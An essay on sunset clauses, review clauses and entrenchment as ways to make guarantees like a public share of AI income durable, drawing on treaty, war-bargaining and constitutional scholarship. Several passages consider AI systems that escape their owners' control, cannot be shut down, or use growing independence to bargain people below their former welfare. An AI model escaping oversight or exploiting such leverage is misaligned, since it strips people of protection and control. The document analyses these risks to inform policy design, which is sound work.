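# Sunset clauses, scheduled renegotiation and the security of revisable guarantees

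## Revisable guarantees and the problem of timing

A guarantee is a promise, in law, treaty or contract, that a party will keep a stated protection or entitlement, such as a payment, an ownership share, a vote or a right. A revisable guarantee also contains terms for changing or ending it. Such terms are common in legislation and trade treaties. They are harder to judge when one side expects to grow much stronger than the other before the guarantee can be revised, and advanced AI could bring that about on a large scale. People may win a share of the wealth AI produces, or protections against whoever controls it, and then live under those terms in a world the drafters could not foresee. A bad settlement may become permanent if nobody can change the terms, but allowing changes may let the stronger side take the protection away.

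Suppose a legislature promises the public a share of AI income. It passes a law now that requires AI companies to hand over 20% of what they earn by running AI systems or selling their use. The law's formula specifies what counts as AI income, who is entitled to a share, and how the money reaches them.

Politicians and companies are already discussing similar ideas. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters, speaking of the public and the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A few weeks later, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reported talks about a government stake in OpenAI. The largest proposal is Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which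 would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. Sanders estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Unlike the 20-in-100 formula, the bill would also give the public a say in how the companies are run, through a seven-member commission that would vote the shares and could block company decisions.

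### Why people might want the promise early, and why they might regret it

People still have bargaining power because companies need workers and customers, governments need votes and taxes, and both need a public that cooperates. If AI systems come to do most of the work, people will have less to withhold, so they will be in a weaker position to ask for promises.

Uncertainty gives the other side a reason to agree early too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares deals made before AI transforms the economy to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes. The essay is mostly about rival states and private individuals, but the same reasoning applies to companies. A company that does not know whether it will be among the winners might accept a rule that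 takes 20 from every winner and spreads it around, but it would have much less reason to accept the rule once it had won.

Terms set early may no longer suit later circumstances. Misfit is the resulting loss, and the 20-in-100 formula could cause it in several ways.

One is that the formula may not cover the things that turn out to be valuable. Forethought sketches three ways in which a society might handle resources that nobody can own today, such as the sun's energy or other stars. It might auction them, in which case people could use money from the formula to buy a share. It might give every citizen an equal tradeable claim, and those claims might become worth so much more than all earlier wealth that 20% of company income would be negligible. Or it might keep the resources in collective hands and not sell them at all, so a vote would be worth more than a payment. Radio spectrum went through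 something similar. In the early twentieth century no one could legally own a slice of it, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first US auction raised more than $600 million.

Public ownership is already difficult to arrange over a much shorter period. Sanders's bill would force large companies that run both AI and other businesses to split them, so that the public gets its stake in the AI part. A formula based on AI income would also have to separate AI from other business, but without splitting the companies. If AI ends up in every product, either nearly all income is AI income or an accountant can argue that very little of it is.

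The value of the guarantee also depends on what the money buys. Twenty units might be ample if AI makes food and medicine cheap, but far too little if AI systems or their owners outbid people for land and energy. Mohseni (2026) raises the second possibility in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a paper on bargaining between people and AI. Drafters can write a separate rule for each outcome they can list, but not for outcomes they haven't thought of.

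Small details can also matter more than the size of the share people are promised. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of national wealth. As Forethought recounts, most people were living through hyperinflation and knew little about equity markets, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. The equal division did not last because the terms let people sell at a time when few could tell what they were selling.

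### Four devices for changing the terms

The obvious response to misfit is to let somebody fix the terms later, and drafters have four standard devices for this.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. For example, the 20-in-100 formula ends in 2040 unless the legislature votes to keep it. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* gives the usual motive, which is to let Parliament judge a law's merits again after a fixed period. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) found that statutes that lapse without a fresh vote make up a significant part of the US Congress's work.

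A review clause obliges the parties to reconsider a rule on a set date, whether or not the rule lapses. For example, a clause might require the legislature and the companies to meet in 2035 and reconsider the figure of 20. The official notes to Britain's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* distinguish a sunset provision, under which the legislation stops having effect, from a review provision, under which somebody has to assess how well it works.

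A renegotiation trigger is a stated event, rather than a date, that reopens the terms. For example, the terms might say that the parties must renegotiate the formula if wages fall below a third of national income.

An amendment threshold is the vote or consent that a change requires. For example, altering the figure of 20 might require the support of two-thirds of the legislature and a majority in a referendum.

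Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by setting a higher threshold for changing it. It can also work in one direction only, so that the legislature could raise the public's 20 to 25 but never cut it to 15. Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes very hard to change for a very long time. It is an outcome rather than a drafting choice. Entrenchment can lead to lock-in, but so can a shift in power without any entrenched rule. If the companies let the formula lapse in 2040 and nobody is ever again in a position to demand a new one, the sunset clause will have made lock-in possible.

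The default is what applies if a review ends without agreement. *After the sunset*, an article on what temporary laws leave behind when they expire, identifies the default as the only difference between permanent and temporary legislation, since permanent laws continue if nobody acts and temporary laws stop. A sunset clause therefore sets both a date and a default, while a bare review clause sets only a date. Someone who reads "review in 2035" still does not know whether people keep their 20 while talks continue without agreement.

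The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the trade pact that replaced NAFTA in 2020, contains all of these devices. Its closing chapter, which the US government publishes as *Final Provisions* (2023), deals separately with each question that a revisable guarantee has to settle.

| Question | Device | Answer in the USMCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When do the terms reopen? | Review clause and sunset clause | Joint review after six years; the pact ends after 16 unless all three countries extend it |
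| What else reopens them? | Renegotiation trigger | If a change to the World Trade Organization's founding agreement alters a provision that the pact borrows, the countries must consult on amending the pact |
| Who decides on a change? | Amendment threshold | All three countries, in writing |
| What applies meanwhile? | Default | The existing terms, with a review every year until the countries extend the pact or it expires |

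The answers partly conflict. Although no country can amend the pact alone, any country can leave it on six months' notice. A high threshold for amendment protects the weaker parties less than it seems to if the strongest party can leave or threaten to.

The first review of the USMCA took place in the summer of 2026. Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the pact and the United States declined, so it stays in force, with annual reviews, until 2036. According to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026), the first Trump administration originally wanted a five-year sunset clause. Canada, Mexico and much of American business resisted because they feared constant uncertainty for investors, and the 16-year renewable term was the compromise. Brookings considers the first review a procedural success. It also reports that the talks took in US tariffs, migration, fentanyl and other matters that had little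 to do with updating the pact, so a scheduled review can reopen disputes beyond the treaty's text.

### What each side can get when the terms reopen

Four ideas from bargaining theory describe what happens in that room.

The disagreement payoff is what each side gets if the parties reach no agreement. Suppose the 2035 review of the 20-in-100 formula fails. If the default is that the formula continues, and somebody enforces it, people keep their 20. If the formula lapses, they get whatever they can without it, which may be less than they had before AI. Mohseni stresses that bargaining protects a party only down to its disagreement payoff, which the other side may be able to push below where the party started. A deal can then be peaceful, voluntary and better for people than no deal, but still leave them poorer than before.

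Bargaining power is the share of the gains from agreement that a side can win, given what each side would get without a deal. Even when a deal leaves both sides better off, one of them can take nearly all of the gains, perhaps because it can wait longer or move faster.

Leverage is what one side can withhold from the other, or the losses it can impose, if talks fail. Workers who can strike have the first kind, and a government that can seize assets has the second. People can lose one kind without losing the other, since an AI company that no longer needs workers may still fear a tax authority.

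The commitment problem is that a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Even if the directors who accept the 20-in-100 formula fully intend to pay, everyone can see that their successors in 2045 may have little to lose by stopping, so everyone discounts the promise from the start. The weaker side may then prefer to act while it still can, for instance by blocking AI development that would have benefited both sides.

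Revisability makes this problem both milder and worse. A party may agree to a short-term promise when it would never agree to a permanent one. Forethought suggests that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was feasible partly because it allowed a review after 30 years, when the signatories would know more about the value of Antarctica's resources. In the same essay, Forethought warns that the new terms will favor whichever party is stronger when a fixed-term deal is renegotiated, and that the parties may race to become stronger before that date. Under a permanent promise, the stronger party would have to break its word to change the terms, but a review clause lets it ask for 5 in place of 20 on the scheduled date.

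### Who the stronger party might be

"The stronger party" can mean two quite different things, and arguments about guarantees go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

It can mean AI systems with their own goals, in the limited sense that they reliably act to bring something about, whatever may or may not be going on inside them. Or it can mean the people and firms that control AI. Mohseni models AI with its own goals but notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the negotiation is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else.

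The 20-in-100 promise would be easier to enforce against a company than against an AI system that had escaped the company's control. A company that accepts the formula is a party to it. Courts can fine the company and imprison its directors, and it may need customers, licences and a friendly government next year. Even if its power over everyone else grew enormously, it could still exercise that power through institutions that people know how to use. An escaped AI system would not have accepted the formula, and fines and prison would not deter it. It would have no reason to keep its former owners' promise unless its training had supplied one or somebody could still cut off its chips and electricity.

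The two kinds of stronger party could also appear one after the other. At a review in 2035 the public might face a handful of very rich firms, and at the next review it might face systems that those firms no longer direct. A protection that depends on shareholders' fear of a lawsuit could work well at the first review but be useless at the second.

### Four positions

People disagree about how open these guarantees should be to renegotiation. One position is that guarantees should expire unless renewed, so that none outlasts its usefulness merely because nobody repealed it. The opposite position is that people should fix guarantees firmly while they still have leverage, because they will have to negotiate anything left open from a weaker position. A third position is to fix a core, such as the public's right to some minimum share, and leave the details, such as the definition of AI income,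 open to revision. A fourth is that enforcement matters more than wording, because a party that nobody can hold to its promise will evade a permanent clause about as easily as a temporary one.

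## The case for guarantees that must be renewed

Supporters of expiry dates begin by questioning whether people consent to the laws they inherit. A legislature that passes the 20-in-100 formula represents the voters who elected it, but people who were children at the time will spend most of their lives under the formula. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson took this doubt to an extreme. He held that every law and constitution naturally lapses after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force and not of right.

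### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson arrived at 19 years by first imagining a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may bind themselves and their land for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one, because any longer burden would fall on people who never agreed to it. Real generations overlap, so he set the limit at the point when most of the adults who made a decision have died. He took a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, covering 23,994 deaths, and supposed a society with that many births a year. It would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

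Jefferson mostly had public debt in mind. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from lenders in Genoa, squandered the money, and put off all interest for 19 years. He thought the next generation would owe the lenders nothing. But the lenders hold a guarantee, and a public with a claim to 20% of AI income would be in much the same position. Jefferson's principle lets later generations drop good promises as well as bad ones.

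Jefferson anticipated the objection that expiry dates are unnecessary because later generations can repeal whatever they dislike. He answered that repeal would be as good as expiry only if majorities could always get their way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass various checks. A bad law can therefore survive for years after most people have turned against it. Modern supporters of sunset clauses still rely on this argument, which doesn't depend on any theory about the rights of the dead.

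In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that Jefferson's scheme would unsettle everything people had built on existing law. Most property rights depend on statutes. If a legislature failed to renew those statutes in time, the rights would vanish, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight people who wanted a new one. Property would start losing value well before the deadline because the rights to it might lapse, and would lose more as the deadline approached. A household deciding in 2038 whether it could rely on its share of AI income to borrow or retire would face the same uncertainty if the formula for that share were due to end in 2040.

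Madison also replied that if procedural obstacles make it hard to repeal a bad law, they make it hard to renew a good one too. On debt, he thought Jefferson had ignored the improvements that the dead leave along with their debts. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, also benefit people who are not yet born. He thought people consent tacitly to laws when they don't object, because otherwise a society would have to ask every new adult to approve every existing law.

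This is a strong objection to making everything lapse. It is weaker against expiry dates on a few large, new and poorly understood commitments, and Madison accepted that the principle was useful in particular cases. Gersen recounts that Madison had already proposed an expiry date for the Impost Act, an early federal law on import duties, and won.

### Who has to act

Elbridge Gerry, a congressman in the same debate, argued for the expiry date on the grounds that without one, the president or a single house of Congress could block repeal.

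Requiring renewal can make a bad rule much less likely to survive. Suppose that a law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, that each decides independently, and that each is 80% likely to oppose a rule that has turned out badly. If the rule is permanent, repealing it requires all three to oppose it, which happens about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the rule lapses unless renewed, keeping it requires all three to support it, which happens less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

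The same calculation applies to a good guarantee. If each of the three is 80% likely to favor it, it survives 99% of the time as permanent law but only 51% of the time when it must be renewed at a sunset. Real politicians don't decide independently, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. An expiry date is therefore most useful when the first version of a rule is likely to be wrong. Gersen reaches the same conclusion, and adds that entrenchment may be the better choice when the first version is likely to be right.

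Expiry dates also change when people spend time and money on a law. Opponents of a permanent law have a reason to attack it in any year, so its supporters must always be ready to defend it. Opponents of a three-year law can save their money until the third year, because blocking renewal then is cheaper than winning repeal in the second. At renewal, supporters face another full round of committees and votes. Gersen finds that the total time and money spent could be higher or lower than for a permanent law. The expiry date clearly moves some of this burden from the legislature that makes the promise to the one that must renew it.

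In return, the later legislature decides with more information, because it can see how the 20-in-100 formula worked and what AI income turned out to be. It may also be calmer. People tend to overestimate a danger that has just become vivid, and politicians often can't refuse to act, so a temporary law lets them respond without a long-term commitment. The later legislature can also question AI companies again, which helps because they know more than legislators about their own costs and profits. A company that misleads a committee in 2030 has to face it again before 2040, and Gersen expects such repeated dealings to make lobbyists more honest.

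His main test case is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, in which Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Early estimates put the insured losses from September 11 at $30 billion to $60 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, were refusing to cover terrorism, and nobody could estimate the odds of another attack. Congress took about 15 months to pass the act, and by then private cover had begun to return. In 2005, Congress extended the act with somewhat higher thresholds for federal help and another expiry date.

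The process seems to have worked as intended, but the insurance industry wasn't candid at the first hearing, even with the prospect of a second. Its witnesses told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable and that private markets could readily insure natural disasters, yet insurers had spent years lobbying for a similar federal backstop for those disasters.

Companies may also behave differently under a law they expect to end, which makes the information misleading. For example, an AI company could delay taking income until after 2040, and the formula would seem to raise less than it would as a permanent law.

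The most important political danger for guarantees is what Gersen calls legislative drift, the risk that a later majority will change or drop what an earlier one agreed. An expiry date ensures that the later majority has a chance to do so, so he considers temporary laws particularly risky when coalitions are unstable. Temporary laws also crowd the legislative agenda, and in 1992 expiring statutes significantly constrained about 56% of congressional committee chairs. A temporary favor is worth less than a permanent one and therefore costs less to obtain, which lets smaller interest groups compete for favors they could not otherwise afford. Gersen thinks this competition could waste more resources overall, though he doubts Madison's prediction that the struggle would intensify as the expiry date approached.

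### Treaties that end on purpose

States often put expiry dates in treaties, where no higher authority can make a partner comply. Using a random sample, Koremenos found in *The Continent of International Law* that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a termination date. If these dates made promises unreliable, one might expect states to avoid them.

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) explains the pattern by treating a limited term as insurance against events that states can't foresee or control when they sign. Her model predicts that states will use limited terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are risk-averse, and less when such terms are burdensome.

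Suppose two states each gain 5 a year from a treaty, and a coming shock will change the split to 9 and 1, with each state equally likely to get the smaller share. Each can expect 5 on average, so a state that cared only about averages would be content with a permanent treaty. A risk-averse state minds falling to 1 more than it enjoys rising to 9. If it values gains by their square root, the gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 4, because the average of √9 and √1 is 2, which is √4. It would prefer a treaty that ends when the shock arrives, followed by new talks that restore 5 each, as long as the talks cost it less than 1 a year.

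Koremenos tested her predictions on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found strong support for them. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes the dataset used in this line of research, which contains 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dated 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged the problems each agreement addressed and a separate set recorded its terms, so that seeing an expiry date could not influence a coder's judgment of how uncertain the situation was. About 60% of the agreements were classed as highly uncertain, either because shocks could substantially change who gained from them or because there was great uncertainty about how they would work in practice.

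These results are good evidence of what negotiators choose but weaker evidence that the choice works, since states in an uncertain field may accept a short term only because nobody will offer a longer one.

Limited terms may also make agreement quicker. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, in another random sample, that agreements without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. The proposed explanation is that parties hold out longer over provisions that will bind them for longer, although the subjects of permanent agreements may also be harder to settle. If people's bargaining power is shrinking as AI improves, a permanent guarantee that takes twice as long to negotiate could come too late to be worth much.

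The coffee trade is a useful example because the parties expected their relative power to change, the problem Koremenos (2002) studies in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted quotas that could change. The quotas were even harder to settle because they also determined how many votes each country had.

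Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. With one, every member had an interest in complying until the agreement ended and then bargaining again. The members kept cooperating through successive agreements, changing the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 agreement.

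Perhaps the best argument for renewal when power is shifting is that a party growing stronger has less reason to break a guarantee it can later renegotiate. A permanent quota would have cost the African growers more each year as their capacity grew, until they earned more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. A fast-growing AI company might likewise keep paying 20% until 2040 if it could then ask for a new rate, but start looking for a way out immediately if the rate were permanent.

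Making a guarantee permanent can also mean that it promises less. Koremenos suggests that the United States has been willing to ratify some permanent human rights treaties because they are vague and require little change in behavior. She contrasts the permanent convention against racial discrimination with the temporary coffee agreements, which arguably committed their members to much more. A company might similarly accept a perpetual duty to share AI's benefits "fairly" but refuse a perpetual duty to share 20%. People might do better with a precise figure that lasts 15 years than with a vague duty that lasts forever.

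The right length for a term depends partly on how quickly the parties can learn from experience. In Koremenos's model (*Loosening the Ties that Bind*, 2001), uncertainty about how an agreement will work makes a limited term more attractive, while noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes it less attractive. If wages fall in the years before a review, for instance, the cause may be a recession rather than the formula, and the parties then learn little from the review. Koremenos's case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 with a 25-year term. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so a limited term can also be a way of reaching a permanent agreement in stages.

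The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a looser arrangement. Seven of its twelve original signatories claimed territory in Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty put the claims on hold and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. After it had been in force for 30 years, any state with decision-making rights could call a review conference. A state that wanted an amendment and failed to get it within two years could then give notice to leave. This right to leave makes Forethought's account of why states signed more plausible. When the 30 years ended in 1991, no state called a conference, and the members agreed instead to ban mining.

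The clause may therefore have helped to win signatures without much harm to the treaty, though this can't be tested. But the treaty continues if nobody acts, so it supports letting parties reopen terms more than it supports making terms expire.

### When institutions stop wearing out

In the past, even rules meant to be permanent eventually changed. Rulers die, rivals overthrow them, and successors reinterpret their instructions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove these causes of change.

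Their argument is that computers can keep a detailed statement of an institution's goals intact for as long as they hold enough copies and correct errors. AI systems designed to pursue those goals could apply the statement to new cases, and could be compared with stored originals to catch any drift. The institution would then never have to hand power to successors with different ideas. If it could also defeat outside challengers economically and militarily, the three researchers think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This depends on people learning to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and on one institution or alliance becoming dominant, neither of which is certain.

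Even a small chance that a guarantee will last that long makes early mistakes much more expensive. Leaving growth aside, a formula that wastes 1% of national income each year costs half a year's income if voters repeal it after 50 years, and a century's income if it lasts for 10,000. A 20-year expiry date would limit the loss to a fifth of a year's income, unless voters renew the formula.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should carry reauthorization clauses, another name for sunset clauses. He finds them most compelling where people don't yet have the wisdom to choose well, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space and the governance of any national or multilateral project to build AGI. He cites Jefferson's letter and Intelsat, a satellite project whose temporary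 first agreements helped bring in other countries.

MacAskill suggests that the term could be a number of years, such as 20, or a set amount of computation. Jefferson based his 19 years on how fast voters die, but AI could change a society much faster than that. If AI systems did a century's worth of research in five years, a 20-year clause would come due far too late, whereas a computation clause would come due sooner. But whoever runs the data centers could influence the date, so someone else would have to be able to check how much computation had been used.

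### Whether people can win the renewal

All of this assumes that the people a guarantee protects can still get it renewed when its term ends. In the example of the two states, a limited term was worth having because new talks restored the split to 5 each. If the shock also left the losing state with nothing to withhold, the new split might be 9 and 1 again, and that state would also have paid for the talks.

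Brazil's position in the coffee talks weakened, but it still held nearly a third of the export quota, so the other members had good reason to keep it in the agreement. A public whose work AI companies no longer needed could be much worse off than Brazil was. Renewal also gives the stronger side something to bargain with. Koremenos notes that the United States sold surplus crops to developing countries under a series of short agreements, and could use the promise of another agreement, or the threat of ending the relationship, to pursue its foreign policy there.

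The US Congress's record of renewals is mixed. Gersen reports that it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. In 2004, an election year, it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but in both, political strength seems to have mattered more than evidence about whether the law worked.

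Repeated renewals add to the risk. A guarantee with a 90% chance of renewal each time has a 59% chance of surviving five renewals and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Any one lapse could cause the lock-in that expiry dates are meant to prevent.

MacAskill warns that people could lose their bargaining power, and that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labor for their economies or armies. He therefore also proposes spreading control of advanced AI among several companies or countries, and giving citizens AI advisers that could help them keep power widely distributed.

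The assumption is easier to accept if the stronger party is a group of firms. People who have lost their jobs may still be able to vote, and a legislature that answers to them could renew the 20-in-100 formula over the firms' objections. Even a unanimous renewal would achieve little against AI systems that nobody can shut down.

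## The case for fixing guarantees while people still have leverage

The case for fixed guarantees starts from the same doubt that people could win a renewal. A guarantee without an end date may become outdated, but people will at least have won it while they still had leverage.

How much misfit is worth accepting depends on how bad the later bargain would be and why the other side can't just promise now to be generous later. Political scientists worked out an explanation for why such promises fall short while trying to explain wars.

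### Why a rising power's promises are worth little

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states in a dispute can nearly always find a division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why leaders who understand this still go to war. Part of his answer is that a state that is getting stronger and a rival that is getting weaker may fight even if they agree on the odds of winning, know each other's aims and would rather avoid the costs of war.

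Suppose two states share land that yields 100 a year. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. The winner would get all the land, but the war would permanently cut the land's yield by a fifth, to 80. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of getting 80 a year, an average of 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the full 100 this year. From next year, though, the rising state could expect 56 a year from a war, so it will accept no less in peace, and the declining state will get at most 44. Compared with fighting now, waiting gives the declining state 44 more this year but 12 less each year after, so within about four years it would have done better to fight.

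Both states would prefer a lasting peace that gave the declining state 65 a year and the rising state 35, since a war this year would be worth only 56 and 24 to them. But both know that next year the rising state could get 56 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 35.

In this account, the declining state attacks because, as Fearon puts it, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it expects an invasion. The rising state would have a reason to go back on its word whatever its leaders were like, so the problem doesn't come from bad intentions.

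Fearon's main illustration is 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to make an attack less tempting. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

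He also describes a possible solution, in which a rising state gives away or limits the sources of its new strength so that it has less to exploit later. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. Designers of guarantees face a similar choice. Sanders's bill would hand over company stock and votes at the start, while the 20-in-100 formula would rely on companies to keep paying. Under the bill, courts would still have to protect the public's ownership, but the companies would already have given up some of their power.

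### How large a shift it takes

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and ordinary politics. It needs four conditions: the parties can't bind themselves to future divisions, each can use some kind of power to secure a share, using it destroys part of what they are dividing, and the share each could secure changes over time. Agreement fails when that share changes from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure for itself.

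Whether the declining state gains by fighting now depends on the size of the change. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 30% to only 50%, it could expect 40 a year from a later war. That would leave up to 60 a year for the declining state, more than the 56 it could get by fighting now, so it could wait.

This helps explain why renegotiation worked for coffee, where Brazil's position weakened only gradually. The coffee agreements are good evidence that parties can renegotiate through moderate shifts in power, but they provide little evidence about a shift as large and fast as people would face if their work lost most of its value within ten years.

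One of the ways Powell lists to secure a share closely resembles entrenchment. A party that expects to lose office may insulate a policy from its successors, even though this makes the policy work less well. He counts this as the same general kind of loss as a war, because both parties could do better if the successors could credibly promise to leave the policy alone. Similarly, with an entrenched 20-in-100 formula, the public would accept some misfit to secure a share while it still could.

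Parties can also lose their position without any confrontation. Powell recounts a later model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its rival slightly stronger, so the rival soon asks for more. As long as each concession shifts power only a little, the state never fights, because each new demand leaves it equally well off fighting or giving way. A guarantee reviewed every five years could shrink in the same way, from 20% to 17% and then to 14%, without the public ever finding a single cut worth the risk of a fight.

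The problem also arises in politics within a country, even though courts and police enforce agreements there. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain freely and enforce the result, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who starts with which rights. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, considered why this fails in politics, where bad policies often survive even though the winners from reform could compensate the losers. He emphasized that whoever holds political power can't make binding promises about their future conduct, because no outside body has the force to make them keep those promises.

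If a ruler's misrule keeps a country poor, the citizens could offer him a pension to step down, and everyone could end up richer. But once he has given up power, they have no need to keep paying him. If he stays and promises to rule better in return for the money, he can break that promise after they pay. AI companies might share the ruler's worry that the public won't keep its side of a deal. A company that agrees to a 20% rate today may fear that a later legislature will demand 60%, so a fixed rate could benefit the company too.

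Laboratory experiments support the basic theory. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had a rising player, whose chance of winning a fight increased between two rounds, make offers in both rounds to a declining player, who chose whether to accept or fight. Fights to prevent the shift were rarer when the shift was smaller, as Powell's condition implies. In another experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, groups did better overall when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when only one side could make commitments and when players had to redistribute political power to use them. We can't infer from small laboratory games how governments or AI companies would behave, but the results suggest that the problem doesn't arise only because the theory assumes perfectly rational players.

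### Bargaining with AI that needs people less

Mohseni applies these ideas to AI systems with their own goals. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, say 100 units, and the AI uses its share for its own goal. Before AI, people have all 100 units. AI then makes each unit people hold more productive, so they need fewer to maintain their previous standard of living, the pre-AI baseline. If productivity triples, they need about 33.

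The AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labor, institutions and infrastructure. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up no more for their cooperation than it gains from it. If it is 50% independent, it would lose 50 of its 100 units of output without people, so it would give up as many as 50 to keep them working. People need 33 units to return to their old standard of living, so some deals benefit both sides. If the AI is 80% independent, it will give up no more than 20 units, so no deal it would accept for the sake of cooperation can restore that standard of living.

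Greater AI capability doesn't affect this limit, because it raises what the AI can produce with people and without them in the same proportion. Competition doesn't remove the limit either: several AIs bidding for human partners could raise people's share to 20 units in the second case, but not to 33.

People may get a bad deal even when a good one is possible. Suppose that if talks failed with the AI that is 50% independent, people would lose half of their former welfare because the AI would outbid them for land and energy. In the model, about 13 units would give people that same reduced welfare, so they would accept anything above 13, and the AI would give anything up to 50. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give about 13, and people would voluntarily accept a deal that left them half as well off as they were before AI. An AI with enough bargaining power could get such a deal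 even while it depended on people completely.

People could therefore become worse off long before AI stops depending on them. Mohseni describes an illustrative path in which AI becomes steadily more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. People fall below the pre-AI baseline when the AI is only about a third independent, although deals that would keep them above that baseline remain possible until the AI is two-thirds independent. Both figures come from invented settings, so they can't be used to predict a date. But if the general order is right, holding off until machines can do most jobs would mean waiting too long.

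People also have leverage if they can impose losses on the AI. Suppose they can destroy a fifth of the full output of the 80% independent AI. It would then give up as many as 40 units to avoid a conflict, more than the 33 people need. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and people can do only the same amount of damage, that damage falls to a fiftieth of its output, and it will give up no more than 22. A threat that protects people at one review could be too weak at the next.

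People also bargain as separate groups. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls computing. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all, the elite stays above its baseline until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a good deal by the time it is half independent. That gap depends on assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Still, it is a reason to make guarantees through a legislature or another collective body, since otherwise the owners of chip factories could make a deal that protects only themselves.

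The urgency depends on AI wanting things that people have. Mohseni accepts that if AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere, people would keep their old standard of living even if talks failed. The worry is much greater if AI has open-ended goals that any extra land or energy would advance.

### Whether to halt or go ahead

The commitment problem arises in Mohseni's model when there is a second round of bargaining. People and the AI first reach an agreement while people are still fairly strong. People can then preserve that agreement by halting the transition to more capable and independent AI, or let the transition continue and bargain again with the stronger AI.

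Suppose a halt gives people 40 and the AI 60. Continuing doubles the total to 200, but without a commitment the new agreement gives people 10 and the AI 190. People therefore halt, and the two sides together lose 100. If the AI could commit in advance to giving people 50 and keeping 150, both would do better than under a halt, and people would let the transition continue.

If the stronger party is a group of companies, a legislature that can still ban large new data centers has the power to halt. A company that wants to avoid a ban has a reason to accept the binding split, even though it would prefer to negotiate later.

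A review date can undo this bargain. If the figures are yearly incomes and the binding split lasts ten years, people gain 10 a year compared with a halt, or 100 in total. If the parties then negotiate from scratch and people get 10, they lose 30 a year compared with a halt. By the fourth year after the review, they are worse off overall than if they had halted at the start. Doubling the term to 20 years delays that point only to the seventh year after the review. People who look further ahead than this will halt, and the AI or the companies will lose their 150 as well.

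The harm comes from putting the 50 at risk after the balance of power has shifted. A review need not cause this harm if it happens early, while people can still threaten a halt, or if it happens later but leaves the old terms in force when talks fail. Without such protection, agreeing to renegotiate amounts to accepting the later distribution of power.

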